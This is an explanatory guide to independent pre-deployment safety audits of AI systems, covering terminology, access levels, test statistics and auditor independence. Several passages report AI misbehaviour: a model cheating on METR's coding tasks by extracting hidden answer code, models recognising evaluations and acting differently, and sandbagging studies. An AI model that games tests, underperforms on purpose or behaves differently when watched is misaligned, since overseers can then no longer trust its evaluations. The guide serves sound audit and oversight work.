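# Independent safety audits of AI systems before deployment: what they require and whether the results are published

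## What an independent safety audit is and how it differs from a company's own tests

An independent safety audit, also called a third-party audit, is an examination of an AI system and the organisation behind it by people who have no stake in the result. The auditors work against stated criteria and report a conclusion. When a hospital starts using a program that reads scans, or a company releases a new chatbot, the public can reasonably ask who checked it, against what criteria, and where to read the result.

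For many ordinary products, someone outside the manufacturer does the checking. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, gives the example of vacuum cleaners. Independent laboratories test parts such as the battery to prevent fires. He said in January 2026 that nobody forced AI companies to bring in outside experts and that "they kind of write their own rules". The companies do test their models and publish some of the results, but the terms they use to describe this work are easy to confuse.

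### The terms

An evaluation tests what a model or system does. For example, researchers might give a model a set of chemistry problems and count the correct answers. Red-teaming is a hostile kind of evaluation in which people try to make the system misbehave in any way they can. Both produce evidence, but deciding whether the result is good enough requires someone to set a criterion and someone to judge the evidence against it. Auditors do the judging, and they may draw on evaluations, red-teaming, internal documents and interviews with staff. They may also verify claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model.

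In certification, an outside body attests that a product or organisation meets a published standard, so a certificate's value depends on what the standard covers. A conformity assessment is the legal procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets a regulation. The maker often carries it out alone, so passing one does not necessarily mean that an outsider checked the product. Under EU product rules, as Brundage and colleagues describe them, manufacturers may declare that their own products comply if they test against agreed standards, keep the technical documentation and accept legal responsibility. For high-risk products, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, must review the design and run tests. The EU's AI Act also lets the maker do the assessment for most of the uses that it classes as high-risk.

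In government testing, a public agency evaluates the AI system. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

### Where the idea came from

In January 2020, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google employees, proposed a method for companies to audit their own AI products before launch. The method borrowed checklists, failure analysis and document trails from aerospace, medicine and finance. The paper objected that outside audits tended to come after a system had harmed its users. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author, criticized laws and bills on algorithms for relying on audits that companies commissioned, carried out, paid for and controlled themselves. It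 compared audit schemes across other industries and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone to account. Much would depend on who selects the auditors, what the auditors are allowed to see and what happens to their findings.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed recent definition in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and ...", together with evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The definition requires auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

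The definition covers the whole organisation. Auditors are to examine the models, the computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, including who decides on a release and whether staff cut corners. The scope is this wide because a developer runs many models at once, including unreleased versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an auditor can be right about the flagship and still miss a riskier system. The company may also guard its public service well but its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards.

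This is a target for future practice. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist when they wrote, and that they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. They also advocate such audits, and Brundage co-founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes them. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists an AI insurance company and several current and former employees of frontier developers among AVERI's donors, though no donor provides a majority of the money.

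### Internal assessment and independent audit compared

Internal assessment is testing or review by the organisation that builds or uses the system, or by others under its direction. The table compares it with an independent audit that works as intended.

| | Internal assessment | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | The company's staff and managers | The auditor, working from criteria fixed beforehand and free to widen the scope |
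| Who has access? | Staff, to almost everything they need | The auditor, to non-public material under a contract or a law |
| Who pays? | The company | Often the company too, on terms that do not depend on the findings |
| Who may publish? | The company | The auditor, with redactions for trade secrets and dangerous details |
| Who can stop the release? | The company's management | Usually still the management, or a regulator where the law gives it that power |

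Real arrangements often fall between an independent audit and a company's own tests. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the company's models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive saved versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. This access looks generous, since most outside testers see only what an ordinary customer sees.

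A company can also influence what an outside team examines. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and picks the employees the team may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so its verdict should be read with care, but these details come from the announcements themselves. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026),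 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a friendlier view because the assessors are credible and, in his view, nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

The four engagements differ too much to share one label. Goodfire will publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is close to an internal assessment done by outsiders. Apollo's work is much closer to an audit, because it is to judge whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

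Control over publication matters most when the findings are bad. Raji and colleagues write in their 2022 paper that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later proved central to the company's product plans. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. An employee who finds a serious fault may need permission to publish it from a manager who doesn't want it published.

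Auditors can rarely stop a release. They can refuse to give a favourable conclusion, but that puts pressure on the company only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator is waiting for one.

### What internal teams do better

Internal teams know the system and can start testing early. Raji and colleagues argued in 2020 that employees can examine training data and intermediate versions of a model, which companies often protect as trade secrets, while an outsider may see only its outputs. Employees can also raise a problem while the design can still be changed, and their findings can contribute to a decision to abandon the product. An outside evaluator usually gets a few weeks at most, and often only days, with a fraction of the developer's staff, tools and computing budget. Outside auditors also use the records that internal teams produce, so a company with poor internal testing is hard to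 audit.

Some industry groups want governments to require internal assessments instead of independent audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), the US telecommunications agency's summary of public comments, records two main objections to compulsory audits. They are expensive, at hundreds of thousands of dollars each according to the US Chamber of Commerce, and accepted standards do not yet exist. The agency considered the costs manageable and favoured requiring independent evaluations where the risk warrants them.

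The objection that audits cost too much has some force for small firms but very little for frontier developers. The lack of standards is harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria for frontier systems is both universally accepted and sufficiently detailed, so for now auditors have to assemble one from the law, industry practice and the company's own published policies. A company whose policy promises very little will easily pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that policy.

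An internal team, however good its work, cannot give outsiders a reason to believe its findings. Some companies have an internal audit department that is separate from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues do not count such departments as independent, though the companies may describe their work that way. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

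### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one on its customers, staff or citizens. OpenAI is both when it offers ChatGPT to the public. A hospital, ministry or bank is more often only a deployer, which licenses a model and builds a system around it.

The hospital writes instructions for the model, connects it to patient records, sets filters and decides which staff will act on the output. Any of these choices can change how the system behaves, and therefore what needs checking. Brundage and colleagues warn that a system built from safe components is not always safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help to cause harm as part of a program that takes many steps with many tools. Developers also supply some customers, including government agencies, with versions that have different safeguards, so a ministry may not be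 running the version that the auditor examined.

The risks of an AI system also depend on what it is used for. Raji and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the same algorithm carries very different risks when it identifies cats and when it identifies tumours. An auditor who has examined only the general model does not know whether a hospital's system misses tumours in that hospital's patients, or whether a bank's system turns down loans it should approve. The auditor may also not have considered the people the system affects. In their 2022 paper, Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software, whose makers attend to the police who use it, while the residents whose safety is at stake may want something else.

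Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a deployer is, in turn, fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying model, though their own proposal covers only developers. Someone checking on a hospital's system should therefore look for two audits, one of the model and one of the system in use. A deployer can also audit its supplier to see whether a product meets the contract. This is called a second-party audit, and it is not independent because the buyer has an interest in the deal.

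### Five arrangements that can pass for an audit

A red team that a company hires and binds to secrecy is doing internal assessment, even if the testers are excellent. The company chooses what they test, keeps the results, and can publish only the favourable findings. Outsiders may never learn who the testers were. When developers release a model, they publish system cards describing its tests, risks and safeguards, and these sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them.

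A government institute's test of an unreleased model is an independent evaluation. The institute sells nothing, and it has sometimes had deeper access than private testers. But the test is not an audit if it covers selected capabilities without judging the developer against a stated standard. Public bodies can carry out audits, and Raji and colleagues give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market. They add that the agency has largely relied on the companies' own benchmarks, which use limited data from past cases, so an official audit is not necessarily thorough.

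An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from an outside audit of an organisation's management system. The standard, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work, including its policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews. The certificate shows that auditors found those arrangements in place when they looked, in the part of the organisation that the certificate names. That part may be only one division or service, so the stated scope is worth checking. The certificate does not show that any particular model passed a safety test, or that anyone outside the company ran one. A company could follow every procedure and still release an unsafe product. The certificate also omits the detailed findings, so it does not replace a published assessment.

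A university benchmark run on the public product is also an independent evaluation. Of the five arrangements, it gives the company the least control and the examiner the least access. It cannot be a pre-deployment check because it starts after release. Raji and colleagues note that such work by academics, journalists and non-profits does not conventionally count as an audit. It has still found faults that official testers missed. Outside researchers found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The US standards institute had regularly tested facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between demographic groups.

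A consultant's review of company documents is the hardest to classify. In most cases it is an internal assessment, since the company picks the consultant, selects the documents and controls the report. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, and Raji and colleagues use the conflicting accounts of that audit to show how a company that controls publication can manipulate a consultant's work. Payment alone does not make a review internal, because companies also pay their financial auditors. Some document reviews do qualify as independent audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude models, examining the company's method, evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In another analysis, METR worked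 partly from an unredacted safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. A review is an internal assessment if the consultant has to rely on documents the company selects and may not discuss what is missing from them.

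## Setting the scope, getting access and testing the system

An audit follows much the same order whatever the AI system does. The auditor lists the claims to check, chooses the criteria, decides which version to test and in what setting, agrees on access with the company, and runs the tests. Finally, the auditor confirms that the tested system is the one people use. Early mistakes do the most harm, because careful testing cannot make up for choosing the wrong version.

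Suppose a large hospital group wants to put a triage assistant on its website. Patients type in their symptoms, and it tells them whether to call an ambulance, go to the emergency department, see a doctor in the next few days or stay at home. A software vendor built the assistant on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. The hospital group expects 50,000 requests a day and wants an independent audit before launch.

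### Listing the claims

An auditor first turns the company's statements about its system into a numbered list of claims that can be checked, and notes what evidence the company offers for each. For example, the claim that a medical AI assistant is "safe" is too vague to check, but an auditor can check the claim that it tells patients with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance, especially if the company says how often it does so.

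METR (2026) worked from such a list when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. One claim was that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals in the model. Another was that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. The first claim gives little assurance without the second, because a model that could hide its goals would also have passed.

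The auditor then decides whether to add anything to the company's list of claims. Testing only those claims is quicker and holds the company to its own words, but it leaves out whatever the company would rather not discuss. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company claiming only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that and learn almost nothing. If the triage vendor claims high accuracy for adults who write in English but makes no claim about children or patients who mention suicide, the auditor should add those groups to the list.

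The purpose of the audit also affects which claims are on the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods or supplement the developer's expertise. An auditor hired only to confirm claims may never look beyond those the company already expects to pass. A reader can check the list by asking how the system might hurt someone and whether any claim covers that harm. If no claim on the triage list covers missed heart attacks, the audit can find no problems and still overlook the main danger.

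### Choosing the criteria

The criteria set how well the system has to perform. Auditors can take them from the law, a published standard or the company's own policy.

Legal criteria have the most authority because the company cannot rewrite them. A new Illinois law, for instance, requires auditors to identify any material deviations from its requirements, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). But statutes are rarely specific enough to set limits on particular errors, such as how many heart attacks a chatbot may miss.

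A standard makes results comparable between companies. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expects the guidance to make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance covers how to measure well, but someone must still decide what result is acceptable.

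The company already has its own policy, which fits the system closely. If the company promises too little in it, the hospital group can add a criterion, such as requiring that the assistant miss no more emergencies than the nurses who now answer the group's telephone line.

The auditor should write down the criteria, whatever their source, before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers record their questions, measures and pass mark in advance. Without this, an auditor who finds 12 harmful answers can decide afterwards that 12 was acceptable. If an audit report gives a score but no pass mark, or does not say when the auditor set the pass mark, the reader cannot rule this out.

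### Fixing the version and the setting

AI products change constantly, so the auditor has to record exactly which version is under test. A thorough audit usually needs tests with the safeguards on, to show what users will get, and with them off, to show what could happen if the safeguards fail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that the safeguards on a public product can obscure what the model is capable of.

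Timing involves a similar trade-off. If the auditor tests an early version, the vendor has time to fix problems but may change the model again before launch, so the results may not describe the released system. Waiting for the final version avoids this but leaves too little time to do much about the results.

The auditor can also test either the bare model or the whole assistant. Testing the bare model is cheaper, and one set of results can serve many customers, but it leaves out the vendor's instructions, the medical guidelines the assistant looks up and the filter that checks each answer.

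Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion that comes from treating one part of a system, or a simplified version of it, as if it were the whole. Suppose the triage assistant passes the auditor's tests in March, when the filter sends every patient who mentions chest pain to the emergency department. In April the emergency department complains about the crowds, and the vendor relaxes the filter. The model has not changed and the audit is still accurate about the March version, but a hospital manager who relies on it in April is wrong about the risk to patients with chest pain. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of abstraction error "configuration drift", and their examples include a new tool, a looser filter and a different rule for which model answers which user.

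A bad choice at this step is fairly easy to spot in the audit report. The report either names the product without giving a version number, date or list of settings, or describes a test of "the model" and then draws conclusions about "the service".

### Agreeing access

What an auditor can find depends heavily on what the company lets them see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of access that later work builds on, using the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing.

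With black-box access, the auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs. This is enough to find harmful answers but not to show that there are none, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries gives no guarantee about a system without further assumptions. The auditor also cannot study the model and its filter separately, and so cannot tell a dangerous model behind a good filter from a safe model. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

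With grey-box access, the auditor can see some of what happens inside the system, often the probabilities behind each answer. A language model writes its answer in small pieces and usually picks each piece at random, with likelier pieces coming up more often. Suppose the triage assistant answers a message about a sudden, severe headache ten times and advises an ambulance every time. An auditor with black-box access would record ten good answers, but an auditor who can see the probabilities might discover that the model had a 3% chance of starting an answer that tells the patient to stay at home. Charnock and colleagues explain that auditors can use such figures to estimate behaviour directly, with fewer trials. However, someone could also use the figures to work out the model's size and design, which is a risk for the developer.

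With white-box access, an auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and train it further. The auditor can search for failures by calculating how each small change to an input would affect the output, which is far more efficient than guessing. Safety training often suppresses dangerous abilities without removing them, so the auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether those abilities return.

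White-box methods can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which this doesn't seem to happen, but one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from that activity, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect and still being researched.

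They add a further kind, outside-the-box access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. For the triage assistant, this might be the most useful kind. An auditor who reads that the vendor adjusted the model using only adult patients' records knows to test it on children, a need that would be less obvious from access to the model alone.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box testing, because it produces concrete evidence of how the particular system behaves. Casper and colleagues would probably agree, since they criticize audits that rely on black-box testing alone. An auditor who had read every document about the triage assistant but never tested it would have little basis for vouching for it.

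Researchers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as black-box access and its raw output scores as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues' glossary lists both as grey-box, but they grant auditors both at their lowest level of assurance, along with black-box access. A contract should therefore specify which versions and records the auditor can access and which features the auditor may turn off.

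Charnock and colleagues also propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with a significant jump in capability.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step-change in capability or a release decision that depends on the results.

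The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, and the three levels are the researchers' own attempt to define it. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, draft EU rules would let the European Commission access model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them for its own evaluations.

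The time evaluators get matters as much as the depth of their access. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that in one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses and rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

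Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. An auditor could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. The RUSI (2026) report on secure access, which Google supported, matches types of access to the security risks they carry. Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites, or run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. A more ambitious method uses secure hardware that hides the model from the auditor and the test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried it, but so far only on small systems not in production.

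These remedies weaken the security objection, but none of them helps if the company doesn't want anyone to examine the system. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should then draw adverse conclusions from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do. Readers can detect inadequate access by comparing the access the auditors had with the conclusions they reached. For example, auditors who could only type questions into the triage assistant can't conclude that it has no hidden faults.

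### Testing the triage assistant

Auditors can test a system with a fixed set of questions or have skilled people search for failures, which is called red-teaming. A fixed set gives a failure rate that another auditor can reproduce. Red-teaming is better at finding the worst failures, but its results depend on who does it and don't include a failure rate. An audit of the triage assistant needs both methods, and the arithmetic below covers only the fixed set.

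Suppose the auditor draws 300 patient messages at random from the kind the hospital really receives, and the assistant gives no harmful answers. This sounds excellent. To see how much it proves, let p be the true share of requests that lead to a harmful answer. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

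(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is just under 0.01, or 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut known as the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3/300, or 1%.

At 50,000 requests a day, a rate of 1% means 500 harmful answers a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but 300 trials without a harmful answer cannot rule out 500 a day. The auditor would need 30,000 such trials to lower the bound to five a day, and 150,000 to lower it to one. Doctors would have to judge every answer, so a hospital is unlikely to pay for that many trials. The hospital will also need other protection, such as a nurse who reviews doubtful cases and close monitoring after launch.

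The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and the assistant gave the same answer to a given scenario every time. The auditor could still report 300 trials with no failures, but the repeats added no information. The bound should therefore be based on 30 trials, which raises it to about 3/30, or 10%, and would allow 5,000 harmful answers a day. If the answers vary between runs, the repeats add some information, and the bound lies between 1% and 10%. Auditors should therefore report the number of different scenarios as well as the number of trials.

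The scenarios also have to resemble real requests, which is the "further assumption" needed to get a bound from a finite number of queries. If the auditor took the 300 messages from a medical textbook, the 1% bound applies to messages written in that style and may not apply to those patients actually send.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A count of zero harmful answers depends on how the grader defines harm. Suppose the assistant tells a man with chest pain to see a doctor today. One grader may call that answer dangerous and another cautious enough. If such answers are common, the choice of grader could decide whether the assistant passes.

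In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon (METR, 2026). eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR had good access by current standards, since OpenAI supplied the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning.

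The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
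|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as a failure because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. But the model might have succeeded without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out avoids treating them as either successes or failures, but it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

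METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had shared. METR handled the problem well by stating its usual rule and publishing all three figures, since an evaluator who wanted to please the company or alarm the public could have published only one.

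### When the model recognises the test

A test is only useful if the system behaves roughly the same way when nobody is testing it. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and if they are more careful then, the results make them look safer than they are. A model can also look less safe than it is, because it may behave badly in a simulation that it recognises as having no real consequences.

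Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. Models also raise the possibility of a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate at which the model voiced this suspicion rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training.

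Reading a model's reasoning does not settle whether it recognises that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, but treats this rate as a lower bound on their awareness, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that models which learn about evaluations during training may behave more safely in them, even when they never mention being evaluated.

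Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested, it became more likely to take misaligned actions in some cases. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. The study does not claim that suspicion caused the difference, and the model may simply become suspicious when the danger is most obvious. In one episode, the model decided that it was in a test, considered that the right answer might be to refuse to pour a liquid, and poured it anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, citing one study in which voiced suspicion had little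 effect on open-weight models and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

So an auditor cannot correct for a model recognising the test by subtracting a few percentage points, and in a bad case the test may yield no usable result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, describes what may be the same case, in which Apollo Research could not produce meaningful results on Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason. Declining was honest, but it left the public without an outside answer to the question Apollo had set out to study.

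A model might also underperform on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The study used ten models and a single team of investigators, too few to estimate how often auditors would succeed. It concluded that people still detect sandbagging better than automated tools do.

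The triage auditor can at least make the test harder for the model to recognise. A message that begins "A 54-year-old man presents with" sounds like an exam question, whereas real patients misspell words and mention the most important symptom last. The auditor should therefore use anonymised patient messages and send them through the same web page that patients use. With white-box access, the auditor could also try suppressing the model's awareness of the test, as Anthropic did, and see whether the advice changes.

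### Checking that the tested system is the deployed one

After testing a system, the auditor has to find out whether the hospital is launching that same system. The simplest way is to ask the vendor for a signed statement that it is. This may be enough where the risk is low, but it will not catch a careless or dishonest vendor.

Alternatively, the auditor can check directly by comparing the version number, instructions and filter settings on the live service with those recorded at the start. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to develop statistical signatures of the models they test. For example, the auditor might send the tested and live systems the same few hundred messages and compare the patterns in their answers. A clear difference would show that something has changed. Similar patterns are weaker evidence that nothing has, because two versions might differ only on rare requests.

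Even if the tested system matches the deployed one on launch day, it may not match after later changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit conclusion should state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and should lapse when one of them changes materially. Without such conditions, readers cannot tell when to stop relying on the report. Brundage and colleagues would review slow-changing things like management once or twice a year, examine new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the live system continuously. They acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to count as material. For the triage assistant, the hospital could set its own rule in the contract, requiring a new test whenever the vendor changes the model, the instructions or the filter.

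### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) because two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could find that the safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access and methods | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss | Estimated feasibility, as of January 2026 |
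|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; some internal documents; private tests, limited red-teaming and a few interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already feasible, with early pilots complete |
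| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and decision records; wider interviews; repeats of the company's own tests; searches for sandbagging | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; internal safety communications; continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception, including tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
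| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspection of hardware; unannounced visits; several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with heavy investment |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call the result an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 draws on arms-control treaty inspections, and the auditor assumes that the company will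 cheat wherever it can.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced systems.

Their timetable already looks optimistic. The period they gave for AAL-2 has passed, and nobody appears to have published an audit at that level, although Brundage said at AVERI's launch that the institute planned pilot audits. METR had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but it looks more like AAL-1. The dates for the two highest levels are more hopes than forecasts, because they depend on investment and on technology that does not yet work at scale.

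The scale does not cover the triage assistant itself, but the hospital can ask its vendor what level of audit the underlying model has had. If it was audited only at AAL-1, the hospital is relying largely on the developer's claims for anything the auditors did not test in those few weeks.

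## Choosing an auditor and keeping the auditor independent

The hospital group now needs someone to audit its triage assistant. The vendor recommends a firm it has used before and offers to pay. The firm may be excellent, but it has a reason to keep the vendor happy, and the hospital can't easily tell whether that affected the report. Frontier developers have similar influence over their assessors. Brundage and colleagues write that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and have a great deal of control over the terms.

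### Where the pressure comes from

Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence. Fixing the fee in advance keeps it from depending on the findings, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Rules in financial auditing often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that the limit for AI may have to be higher because there are so few frontier developers. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Disclosure is easy, but it only tells readers about a conflict and doesn't remove it.

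A stronger remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. An auditor paid from such a fund would no longer depend on one company, but might still depend on the industry if an industry body ran it. Insurers have a better reason to want accurate reports, because they lose money when they misjudge a risk, but they may care less about harms that their policies don't cover. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding model, because there is little evidence on which works, but they wanted progress away from company payment by the end of 2026.

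A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as something member firms use "where appropriate" to support their internal teams. That leaves the developer to decide when an outside assessment is needed. A regulator or an independent body could choose the auditor instead, perhaps by drawing lots among qualified firms. The company would then have to share confidential information with an auditor it did not choose, and the auditor might know less about that kind of system than one the company would have hired.

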